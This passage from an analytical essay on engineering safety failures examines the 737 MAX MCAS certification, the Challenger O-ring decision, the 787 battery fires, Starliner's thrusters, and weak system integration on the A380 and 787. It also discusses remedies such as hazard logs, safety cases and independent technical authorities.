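5. Five seconds after they released the switches, the reading was still high, and MCAS started again.

The fifth step made sense if the reading was correct. Lowering the nose would then reduce the real angle of attack, the reading would drop, and MCAS would return the stabilizer to its original position. But a faulty sensor could keep showing a high angle whatever the aircraft did, so MCAS might never receive the signal to stop.

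Let *a* be the number of degrees that MCAS adds in each activation, and *r* the number that the pilots take back afterwards. After *n* activations, the stabilizer has moved nose-down by

*n*(*a* − *r*)

Boeing concluded that several false activations of MCAS were no worse than one because it assumed that pilots would fully restore the trim each time. If they reversed only 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees after each activation, the stabilizer would be 3 degrees out of position after three activations, more than MCAS could move it in one.

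The NTSB described three flights with this fault, the first of them on the same aircraft that crashed as Lion Air 610 the next day:

| | Lion Air, October 28, 2018 | Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 10, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor compared with the right | About 20 degrees higher | About 20 degrees higher | Up to 59 degrees higher |
| MCAS activations | Several | More than 20 | Four |
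| What the pilots did | Switched off the electric trim and trimmed by hand | Countered MCAS with the trim switches, but not fully at the end | Switched off the electric trim, then apparently switched it on again |
| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | Crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people | Crashed near Ejere, killing 157 people |

The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, as the emergency procedure required, but the aircraft was still out of trim. With it off, they could move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel by hand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this takes more force the faster the aircraft flies and the further it is out of trim. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce this force. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had switched the system back on.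 Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

### More authority, little new analysis

MCAS became much more powerful during development. The first version worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft handled unacceptably at low speed when it was near a stall, and in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so the new version had to move it further, by up to 2.5 degrees.

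Boeing did not update its system safety assessment when it added low-speed values for MCAS to the software requirements. The assessment covered Revision C of the requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing considered the high-speed case the critical one and saw no need to revise the assessment.

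Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator after the change, and that its classification had stayed the same. Both accounts can be true, because Boeing could run a simulator session without revising its safety assessment. The simulator tests reproduced only the larger stabilizer movement, not the sensor failure behind it.

The classification determined how much protection the design needed. Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". A major failure could reduce control or increase the crew's workload, but Boeing expected the pilots to cope with it. The rating therefore depended on an assumption about how they would respond.

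For conditions outside normal flight, Boeing used the stricter rating "hazardous", which allowed a probability of at most 10⁻⁷. It multiplied the probability of a system failure by 10⁻³, the chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ would have met that limit. The reviewers objected that the FAA had intended the 10⁻³ figure for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

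Boeing had also analyzed what it considered the worst combination of failures for the angle-of-attack system, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives a false value. It had already rated this case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But one false sensor is far more likely than two simultaneous failures, and MCAS made it much more dangerous. The worst-case analysis gave Boeing no reason to re-examine the single-sensor failure.

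### A single sensor

MCAS treated a high reading from one sensor as proof of a high angle of attack. It did not compare that reading with the 737 MAX's second sensor, which gave much lower readings throughout the accident flights. By contrast, the A330 in the Qantas accident compared three sensors, although its algorithm mishandled repeated spikes.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing engineers questioned MCAS's reliance on one sensor in 2015 and asked in 2016 whether pilots could counter repeated activations. Their colleagues did not investigate these concerns thoroughly, and no rule required Boeing to report them to the FAA. The aircraft's chief project engineer later told the committee's staff that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

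Part of the explanation may be that MCAS did not look new. Boeing already used a function of that name on a military tanker based on the 767, and it built the 737 version into an existing single-channel system for automatic trim. The reviewers criticised Boeing for reusing data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking closely enough that they still applied, as also happened with Ariane 5's inertial unit.

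### Four seconds to respond

With no protection against a false reading in the software, the design relied on the pilots. FAA guidance commonly allowed one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. In four seconds, the stabilizer would move

4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome.

The guidance was written for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and deliberately wait before correcting it. Manufacturers used the same figures to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond to an unexpected fault. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the figures. The three-second figure dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. In later FAA studies, private pilots sometimes took many seconds or even minutes to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study of airline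 pilots found much longer response times than the guidance assumed, even when the pilots expected the event.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a flight simulator. He found the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. MCAS moves the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in ten seconds it would move it 2.7 degrees, two and a half times what Boeing assumed. Levin reported that a Boeing employee asked in an email whether the risk rating should be higher, but the company concluded that crews would typically respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never told the FAA, airlines or their pilots about the test.

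The test pilot's slow response was a good reason to test more pilots, or to design the system so that a 10-second delay would not matter. A single response is weak evidence of how long pilots usually take, but a safety assessment also has to cover pilots who respond slowly, and a test pilot in a simulator probably has an advantage over an airline crew shortly after take-off.

Boeing also expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a "runaway stabilizer" and follow the procedure for it. But MCAS stopped when the pilots trimmed, then started again five seconds later, so the movement was not continuous. The pilots also did not know that MCAS existed. On March 30, 2016, hours after senior managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed.

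### One fault and many alerts

The same false angle that triggered MCAS also affected other instruments. On both accident flights, the captain's column started shaking to warn of a stall, and the crew received alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed.

Boeing's simulator tests left all of this out. The engineers just made the stabilizer move, so the test pilots felt the column get heavier and saw the trim wheel turn, with nothing else to distract them. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the response to a false activation whatever its cause. Ignoring the cause is reasonable if it has no other effects, but here it also determined what else the pilots had to deal with.

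A crew facing several alerts has to decide which to deal with first. On the Lion Air flight that landed safely, the pilots went through three checklists with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, who recognised the problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that MCAS had invalidated assumptions about how crews would respond to a false angle of attack, and that Boeing had carried these assumptions over from earlier aircraft without formally checking them.

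An alert comparing the two angle-of-attack sensors might have pointed to the common cause. The design required one, but it did not work on many of the aircraft Boeing delivered. Levin reported that an engineer who reviewed designs on the FAA's behalf knew about this in 2017 and 2018 and did not tell the agency. Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the factors in the Lion Air crash.

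### What the FAA knew

The FAA could question Boeing's assumptions only if it knew about them. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to the agency as an addition to the existing trim system. A company document warned that presenting it as a new function could lead to "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra training. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots moving from the older 737 needed simulator training. That agreement could have cost Boeing $200 million to $400 million.

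The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that its significance was hard to see because Boeing had spread the description over several documents and briefed separate groups. FAA engineers could not have learned from the certification documents which sensor inputs MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The FAA group that decided on pilot training was not fully aware of MCAS.

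The agency also gave much of the review back to Boeing. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, but later delegated it. Its office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500. The reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, though they did not object to delegation itself.

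Accounts differ on how far this was deliberate. The House staff describe a "culture of concealment", and in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In 2022, a jury acquitted one of them, the only person charged. The technical review's explanation relies less on intent, since even an honest description of MCAS could have failed to reach the right people if nobody had been responsible for putting it together.

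### The crews and the mechanics

Maintenance and reporting failures added to the problems with Boeing's design. Lion Air's mechanics had fitted a refurbished sensor the day before Flight 610. Indonesia's final report, from October 2019, concluded that an American repair shop had calibrated it incorrectly, and investigators could not confirm that the mechanics had tested it properly. One mechanic supplied photographs of the repair, but they showed a different aircraft. The captain of the previous flight reported some of the alerts but did not mention the shaking control column or the switches that had solved the problem, so the next crew lacked the most useful information.

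The House staff defend the pilots by pointing to their experience. Both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, and the Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500, although his first officer had only 207. But flight hours are weak evidence of how well a pilot handles an emergency. The Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air first officer had struggled with aircraft handling in training, and he was flying when the last MCAS inputs went uncorrected.

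Investigators disagreed more sharply about the Ethiopian crash. In their final report, in December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators blamed the repeated MCAS commands. In its published comments, the NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had neglected the crew's performance. It argued that the pilots had not used the electric trim enough and had left the engine thrust too high, which let the aircraft speed up. France's accident investigators made similar criticisms. The Ethiopian investigators also suspected an electrical fault in the sensor, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck it.

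The criticism of the crew is partly fair, because airlines had received instructions after the Lion Air crash, and Levin found that Ethiopian Airlines had even explained MCAS to its pilots. But it does little to defend the design. The NTSB's 2019 report, which did not assess the pilots' conduct, noted that experts generally expect an aircraft to limit the consequences of human error. In an NTSB announcement at the time, the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what these crews faced. The cause of the sensor failure matters even less for judging MCAS, which should have tolerated a false reading whether a bird strike or bad wiring caused it.

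### The redesign and the new rules

In its review of the redesign, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second. The new software, which the agency made mandatory in November 2020, works differently in three respects:

- It compares both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight.
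- It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- It cannot move the stabilizer so far that the pilots are unable to compensate with the column alone.

When the two sensors disagree, the software can't tell which is right, so it has to do without both. That is safe only if the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review saw encouraging but limited evidence that it can. Its members noted nothing unsafe in a short simulator session of high-speed turns without MCAS, and Boeing's flights without the wider trim system also went well. The members still asked the FAA to examine how the aircraft stalls without such aids. The other two changes protect against errors that the sensor comparison misses and make the design much less dependent on pilots responding within four seconds.

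The FAA also required simulator training for pilots, which Boeing had tried hard to avoid. European regulators let the aircraft fly again in January 2021 but wanted a third source for the angle of attack, calculated from other instruments.

Congress changed the certification process in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA has to check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates approval of that feature. In 2024, the FAA updated its rule on system safety assessments, which the technical review had urged it to do. An expert group had proposed the main changes to that rule in the early 2000s.

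The 2020 law also required newly certified airliners to have a modern system for prioritising alerts, which the 737 lacks. In December 2022, Congress exempted the two versions of the MAX still awaiting certification, the MAX 7 and MAX 10. In return, Boeing has to add the improved angle-of-attack system and a way to silence a false stall warning, and airlines have to fit both to existing aircraft within three years of the MAX 10's certification. At the start of 2026, the FAA had not certified either version, so the three-year period had not begun.

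## Safety knowledge lost between contractors and agencies

Boeing's engineers knew things about MCAS that the FAA did not, and the same can happen whenever one organisation holds a fact and another makes the decision. Suppose a supplier discovers that its pump leaks below 5°C, and a customer is about to start the pump on a freezing night. The warning can fail in four ways:

- **It was not a deliverable.** The contract asked for a pump and a test certificate, so the supplier kept the result to itself and the customer never asked.
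- **A manager summarised it upward.** The engineer's report became "some leakage, acceptable", and the director never saw the temperature.
- **It fell outside the reader's remit.** The result went to a reviewer whose job was to check the wiring.
- **Someone reversed the burden of proof.** Everyone heard about the leak, but the director decided to go ahead unless the engineer could prove that the pump would fail that night.

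More access to documents would solve only some of these problems. A director who demands proof of failure already has the fact.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the loss to a joint in the right solid rocket motor, where the seals let hot gas escape. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, made the motors under a contract that NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed. The seals in each joint were two rubber O-rings, which stiffen in the cold and seal more slowly.

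Engineers at both organisations had seen damaged O-rings on earlier flights. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol wrote a memo about the problem to Bob Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering. On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers persuaded Lund to recommend against flying. In a teleconference with Marshall he first did so, then reversed himself under pressure from NASA and his own management, as the Online Ethics Center recounts. By the next morning, the people involved knew very different things:

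| Who | What they knew |
|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | The history of damage, and their own continued opposition to the launch |
| Thiokol's senior managers | The same, but they had approved the launch |
| Marshall's project managers, Lawrence Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz | Thiokol's advice not to launch below 53°F (12°C), and its withdrawal |
| The senior NASA officials who made the launch decision | Neither the advice nor the dispute |

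Reinartz did not pass the engineers' concerns on to the senior officials. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager at the launch site, found this out and later told the Commission about the teleconference.

Lund told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to show that a motor was ready to fly, but that night he felt he had to prove it wasn't. He couldn't, because no shuttle had flown in such cold. Marshall's managers also pointed out that hot gas had passed an O-ring on a flight at 75°F.

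The flight record supported the engineers better than their charts did, because the charts left out flights without damage. The Commission later counted O-ring damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, and on three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been

(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.003

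or about 1 in 300. This is a rough calculation, since it chooses the dividing line after looking at the data, but it uses only information that NASA and Thiokol already had.

The Rogers Commission thought that the senior officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts, and it blamed managers at Marshall and Thiokol for not telling them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident. She found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, which did not require Reinartz to report Thiokol's objection once the company had withdrawn it. More broadly, she argued that engineers and managers had both accepted the damage step by step over several years. Each time they judged a new kind of damage tolerable, they came to expect it, a process she called the normalization of deviance.

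A briefing at NASA headquarters in August 1985 supports Vaughan. The Commission concluded that the briefing covered the history of O-ring damage in enough detail to require action before the next flight, yet the flights continued. After its own inquiry in 1986, the House Committee on Science and Technology also considered years of poor technical decisions more fundamental than poor communication. But the briefing did not include a contractor's advice against a particular launch, which was much rarer than a report of damage. The Commission may well be right that such advice would have stopped the Challenger launch, though Vaughan explains better why the shuttle was still flying with the O-ring joint.

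### The 787 battery

On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire on a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, a battery failure forced another 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan. In the Boston fire, one of the battery's eight lithium-ion cells heated up uncontrollably (thermal runaway) after an internal short circuit, and the heat spread to the other seven. The aircraft's safety assessment did not cover this possibility. The main account is the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

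Boeing had hired the French company Thales to supply part of the electrical system, and Thales had hired GS Yuasa, a Japanese manufacturer, to make the battery. The belief that one cell's failure would not spread passed between the companies and the FAA as follows:

1. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a development battery. The cell released smoke and the neighbouring cells warmed up, but they did not vent.
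2. GS Yuasa, Thales and Boeing concluded that thermal runaway in one cell would not spread or cause a fire.
3. Boeing relied on this conclusion in its safety assessment without identifying it as an assumption. The battery's specification therefore contained no requirement for what should happen with one cell in thermal runaway.
4. FAA engineers, and Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf, reviewed the assessment. With no such requirement in the specification, they were less likely to notice that a test was missing.

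The FAA had set a special condition requiring the battery's design to prevent self-sustaining rises in temperature. But no certification document connected that condition to the assumption or its supporting evidence, and the NTSB found no mention of the assumption in the available minutes of the monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA.

The original test also differed from conditions on the aircraft, where the battery's case was electrically grounded. After the incidents, Japanese and American investigators repeated the nail test under other conditions:

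| Test | Case grounded? | Temperature | Did the runaway spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | Typical for the equipment bay in flight, 50–59°F | No |
| Japanese investigators | No | 86°F | No |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 86°F | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 158°F | Yes |
| NTSB and Underwriters Laboratories | No | 158°F | Yes |

Five tests are too few to reliably separate the effects of grounding and heat, but either may have been enough. The battery's specified maximum was 158°F, so the companies knew that the 2006 test had not covered its full range. The grounding of the case depended on how it was installed in the aircraft. Boeing controlled the installation, but GS Yuasa ran the test.

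The estimate of how often a cell would vent had a similar weakness. GS Yuasa had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, and none had failed. From this, Boeing derived a rate of one venting in 10 million flight hours. The 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours by the time of the second incident, so the expected number was at most

52,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0052

Instead there were two. As with Ariane 5's guidance unit, a good record in one setting had been accepted without comparing that setting with the new one. The NTSB found no documented analysis of whether the industrial cells had faced the same stresses as cells on an aircraft.

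Supervision of suppliers did not fill the gap either. Boeing left audits of GS Yuasa to Thales, and its own inspector at the factory could check only the items on an agreed list. The FAA never audited GS Yuasa before the Boston fire, because it considered the battery redundant and therefore not critical. The NTSB found that the manufacturing process allowed defects that could cause short circuits.

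A joint FAA and Boeing team concluded in 2014 that the 787 was soundly designed and that both organisations had effective processes for correcting problems. This is weak evidence against the NTSB's criticism because the team was judging its own organisations. The team also acknowledged some of the problems in its recommendations, such as making sure that suppliers fully understood their responsibilities.

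### Starliner

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and the capsule could not move forward until the crew and controllers recovered four of them. NASA brought the capsule back without a crew that September, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

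NASA (2026) released the findings of an independent investigation the following February. The 312-page report has many redactions in its sections on the thrusters and helium leaks, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), so outsiders can assess the organisational findings better than the technical ones.

Spacecraft engineers qualify a part by showing that it works in the conditions it will meet in flight. Tests before Starliner's first uncrewed flight in 2019 had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits. Thrusters then failed on that flight and on the second uncrewed flight in 2022. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the investigations of those flights often stopped before reaching the direct cause. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without settling whether the thrusters would exceed their heat limits, and the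 investigators concluded that accepting it had misrepresented how serious the problem was.

Here the agency had the warning but softened it. Other information never reached NASA in time. Since early development, the capsule had lacked the required backup for the engine burns that bring it out of orbit, but SpaceQ (2026) reports that nobody identified the flaw until shortly before the crewed flight.

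The contract partly explains this, because NASA was buying a transport service and Boeing owned the vehicle. *NASA on Starliner* (Zimmerman, 2026) quotes the investigators as writing that NASA teams could not give feedback during key design phases or insist that Boeing resolve their comments. A separate audit by the agency's inspector general, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* (NASA OIG, 2026), found that NASA had limited rights to Boeing's flight simulator training data but did not use them, so it never fully analysed the failures in those simulations.

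During the debate over how to bring the astronauts home, some participants felt that NASA had to prove Starliner unsafe, much as Lund had felt about Challenger's motors. This time the cautious side prevailed, and the capsule returned empty. Another thruster failed during the descent, leaving only one to control motion in that direction. The Space Review quotes the investigators' conclusion that a crew would have died if that one had failed too.

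Zimmerman, who writes a blog on spaceflight, blames Boeing and thinks NASA should simply buy from better companies. SpaceX also worked under a fixed-price contract in the same programme, and NASA OIG counts 12 crewed missions since the company's certification in 2020. Limited government access does not have to lead to a bad spacecraft. But a customer needs data to tell which supplier has done good work, ideally before a crew flies.

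### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The simplest remedy is to write data rights into the contract, so that failed tests, qualification limits and the analyses behind them become deliverables. On Starliner, broader rights might have revealed problems earlier, but NASA failed to use the rights it had, which shows that access isn't enough without people who have the time and knowledge to read the data. The inspector general warned that staff shortages could weaken oversight further, and Isaacman wants to rebuild NASA's own engineering workforce, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

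An independent technical authority is a group of engineers who control safety requirements and any exceptions to them, and who do not answer to the manager responsible for cost and schedule. Investigators recommended that NASA set one up after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The best evidence that the arrangement works comes from the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which Leveson describes in *Engineering a Safer World*. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It started SUBSAFE after the last of these losses, and has since lost only one submarine, which SUBSAFE had not certified. However, the programme also introduced strict audits and records of materials, so independence alone does not explain the improvement. NASA already had technical authorities when it launched Starliner's crew, so having them does not always prevent the problems they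 are meant to prevent.

A shared hazard log lists each known danger, who is responsible for it and what remains to be done. If a later summary understates a danger, readers can still see the original entry. This works only if nobody can close an entry before the problem is solved. Five days before Challenger's launch, an entry in the problem-tracking system at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center marked the O-ring problem as closed, although nobody had fixed the joint.

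A safety case goes further by setting out an argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Such a document can fail, as it did for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards in the safety case open and another 30% unclassified, without making this clear to the Ministry of Defence. Many people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

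A list of assumptions makes a safety case harder to treat as a formality, because a reviewer can compare each claim with the evidence for it. For the 787, an entry could have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Thermal runaway in one cell does not spread to others |
| Evidence | One nail test, on a development battery |
| Conditions not covered | Grounded case, maximum temperature, final design, repeated trials |
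| If the assumption is false | The whole battery may burn, a catastrophic hazard |
| Next step | Test the battery as installed, or contain a fire in all eight cells |

The NTSB thought that stating such an assumption explicitly would probably have led reviewers to demand more tests or a safer design. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about what people would have done. In November 2014, the NTSB asked Boeing to validate the conclusions of its safety assessments for new technology. But a rule limited to new technology could easily miss a familiar-looking system like MCAS, which Boeing made more powerful sixteen months later without updating the system's safety assessment.

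Engineers can also reduce their dependence on an assumption. ARP 4754, an aviation guideline cited by the NTSB, suggests showing that the design limits the damage if an important assumption is wrong. Boeing did this after the 787 was grounded. It added insulation between the battery's cells. It also put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside, so heat and smoke can escape safely even if a fire spreads to every cell.

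## Projects without an effective integrator

In a large project, the integrator is the person or organisation with the authority and duty to make the whole system work. The integrator's job is to check each team's assumptions against the rest of the design. The Airbus A380, the Boeing 787 and the American website HealthCare.gov all suffered because nobody did this job well enough, although each also had problems that no integrator could have removed.

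### What an integrator does

Suppose a team in one country moves a bracket inside an aircraft by 3 cm to make room for a pipe. The integrator keeps a model of the whole aircraft, which shows that a bundle of wires designed in another country runs through that bracket. If the wiring team thinks the pipe should move instead, the integrator decides which change to make and who pays for it. It also sets a date for fitting the pipe, bracket and wires together, since each team would otherwise test its own part on its own schedule. If the wires are too short, the integrator can refuse to send the section to final assembly.

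Refusing is usually the hardest part. It costs money immediately and in public, while the defect may not cause trouble for months.

The integrator can be the customer, the main manufacturer or a company hired for the purpose. A customer may not have enough engineers for the work, and a company that also builds some of the parts has a reason to approve them. The US Coast Guard had the second problem with Deepwater, a programme to renew its fleet. In 2002 it hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman as integrator, and the two companies also supplied much of the equipment. After the programme lengthened eight patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet, their hulls buckled, and the Coast Guard withdrew all eight in 2006. It took over the integrator's role the following year, and Congress restricted the use of contractors as integrators in military programmes. After the launch of HealthCare.gov,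 the Congressional Research Service's *Contractors and HealthCare.gov* (2014) still listed whether to hire one among its open questions.

### The A380's wiring

Airbus planned to build the A380's nose in France, its fuselage in Germany, its wings in Britain and its tail in Spain, according to The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006). Final assembly took place in Toulouse. The aircraft needed 530 km of wiring, with more than 100,000 wires and 40,300 connectors, according to *Airbus*, a case study by the project management consultancy Calleam.

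Factories cut aircraft wires to length in advance and tie them into bundles called harnesses, so a harness has to match its route through the structure. Airbus engineers in Germany and Spain designed harnesses with version 4 of a program called Catia, while those in France and Britain used version 5. Shelley explains in *What can go wrong when you give IT the large* that the engineers in Hamburg therefore could not add their wiring changes to the shared three-dimensional model in France. Airbus's model of the whole aircraft was out of date, and workers in Toulouse then found that harnesses made exactly to specification did not fit.

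Small differences between a drawing and the real structure add up over a long route. If a wire turns a right-angled corner with radius *r*, it takes a shorter path than one that goes all the way into the corner, and saves

(2 − π/2)*r* ≈ 0.43*r*

Suppose, for illustration, that the designer's model shows bends with a radius of 5 cm, but the brackets in the aircraft force the wire into bends of 3 cm. The wire will be 0.43 × 2 = 0.86 cm too short at each bend. After ten bends it will be 8.6 cm too short, and the connector at its end will not reach.

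Airbus's chief executive, Noël Forgeard, had asked engineers in all the countries to work on one design system, but Hamburg did not keep up, and he may not have had enough power to insist. Airbus had been a partnership of national companies until 2001, and its parent company, EADS, had one French and one German chief executive. DW's *Overruns Force Re-Think* describes the division of production as a way to keep all the partner countries happy. Aviation Strategy's *Airbus* recounts that the company also delayed announcing a French chief operating officer until it could find a prominent German to balance him. Christian Streiff, who became chief executive during the crisis, blamed the incomplete merging of the national companies. According to Wings, he resigned in October 2006, after three months, because he could not overcome the politics.

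Singapore Airlines received the first A380 in October 2007, almost two years late. FlightGlobal's *Airbus reveals latest A380 delay will cost EADS €2.8 billion* reports that the delay EADS announced in October 2006 would reduce its pre-tax earnings by €2.8 billion up to 2010. EADS had already put the cost of an earlier delay at about €2 billion. AviationPros' *A380's Wiring Fix for Just One Plane, Not Whole Fleet* gives a total of about €5 billion in lost profits, which is consistent with those two figures.

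DW's *Airbus A380 Delayed Again* (2006) mentions repeated reports of another cause besides the incompatible software, which was that Airbus had underestimated the work of adapting the wiring to each airline, especially for in-flight entertainment. Both explanations are probably right. Each airline's requests meant more changes to the wiring, and the incompatible software made each change harder to pass on. Even a strong integrator would have had to deal with the requests, but it could have made every site switch to the same software before anyone started making the wiring.

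Airbus's remedy supports this. It wired the first 25 production aircraft largely by hand, then moved to harnesses that its engineers had designed with common tools. Of the three projects, the A380 has the clearest case for blaming a weak integrator, because a simple decision would have prevented much of the trouble and the chief executive had already tried to make it.

### The 787's partners

Boeing launched the 787 in 2004 and planned to deliver the first one in May 2008. On earlier aircraft, it had often given suppliers finished drawings to build from. This time, about 50 first-tier partners took on much of the detailed design. They hired their own suppliers, paid part of the development costs, and were supposed to deliver large sections with the wiring and other equipment already installed, so that Boeing would only have to join the sections. Christopher Tang and Joshua Zimmerman report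 in *Managing New Product Development and Supply Chain Risks* (2009) that Boeing hoped to cut development from six years to four and its cost from $10 billion to $6 billion. Final assembly was supposed to take three days.

The partners therefore became integrators of their own sections, though some had little experience of that job. The first sections reached Boeing's factory near Seattle in 2007 with much of the work unfinished and many parts missing. Boeing's workers had to complete jobs they had not planned for, sometimes without proper records of what the partner had already done. The nose section and the section behind it were about 0.3 inches out of line where they joined. Boeing showed the first 787 to the public that July, but the aircraft was largely an empty shell, partly held together by temporary fasteners.

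Boeing had an online system to track its suppliers' progress, which should have given it a view of the whole project. But Tang and Zimmerman found that some lower-tier suppliers did not enter accurate information on time, so Boeing and its main partners learned of delays late. As with the A380, the integrator relied on a model of the whole project that did not match what was happening in the factories.

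L. J. Hart-Smith, a Boeing engineer who came from McDonnell Douglas, had warned about this kind of arrangement in 2001 in *Out-Sourced Profits*, a paper he presented at an internal company symposium. He argued that a manufacturer that outsources most of its work can perform no better than its least capable supplier unless it provides suppliers with on-site engineers and quality inspectors. He said that making the parts fit together would still cost money, even if the work was done elsewhere. He also expected suppliers to run little risk, because the main manufacturer would have to rescue any that got into serious trouble.

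Boeing had to rescue some of its suppliers. Vought built the rear fuselage in South Carolina, next to a plant where it and the Italian company Alenia joined the middle sections. Boeing bought Vought's share of the joint plant in 2008, Vought's rear fuselage factory in July 2009, and Alenia's share of the joint plant that December. The rear fuselage factory alone cost about $1 billion in cash and forgiven advances. In 2011 Jim Albaugh, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, said the company had spent more on recovering than it would have spent by keeping the key technologies closer to home. He was well placed to know, though he was criticising decisions that others had made before he took over.

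The first 787 reached All Nippon Airways in September 2011, 40 months late. The partners caused only part of the delay. A shortage of fasteners held up the early aircraft, and Boeing's machinists went on strike for about eight weeks in 2008. In 2009 Boeing had to reinforce the aircraft where the wing meets the body, after tests revealed damage that its computer model had not predicted. About half of the aircraft's weight was composite material, mostly carbon fibre, and Boeing had never built an airliner that way.

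The order of events helps to separate these causes. By April 2008, before the strike and the problem with the wing, Boeing had delayed the first delivery by 14 to 16 months, to the third quarter of 2009. This was more than a third of the total delay, and Boeing mainly blamed it on unfinished work that had arrived from suppliers. Poor integration probably explains most of the first year's delay and a smaller part of what followed. This estimate is rough, because the later problems might have been easier to solve in a project that was not already in disorder.

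Boeing later bought back a larger supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, which was formed from the Wichita factories Boeing sold in 2005. Spirit built the 787's nose section and most of the 737's fuselage. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing's workers had removed the panel so that Spirit's staff could repair faulty rivets, and someone had put it back without its four bolts. Boeing agreed that July to buy Spirit for $4.7 billion in shares and completed the purchase in December 2025.

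This is mixed evidence for owning suppliers. The rivets were Spirit's mistake, but the bolts went missing in Boeing's own factory, and the NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision. In March 2024, before the purchase, Boeing stopped accepting fuselages with known defects, and it later said the number of defects had fallen by about 80%. That is the company's own figure, but it suggests that the power to refuse a part can matter more than who owns the factory.

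### HealthCare.gov before the launch

HealthCare.gov opened on October 1, 2013, to let people in 36 states compare and buy health insurance. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, was responsible for it. The main account is a 2016 case study by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), which interviewed 86 people and searched about 2.5 million documents.

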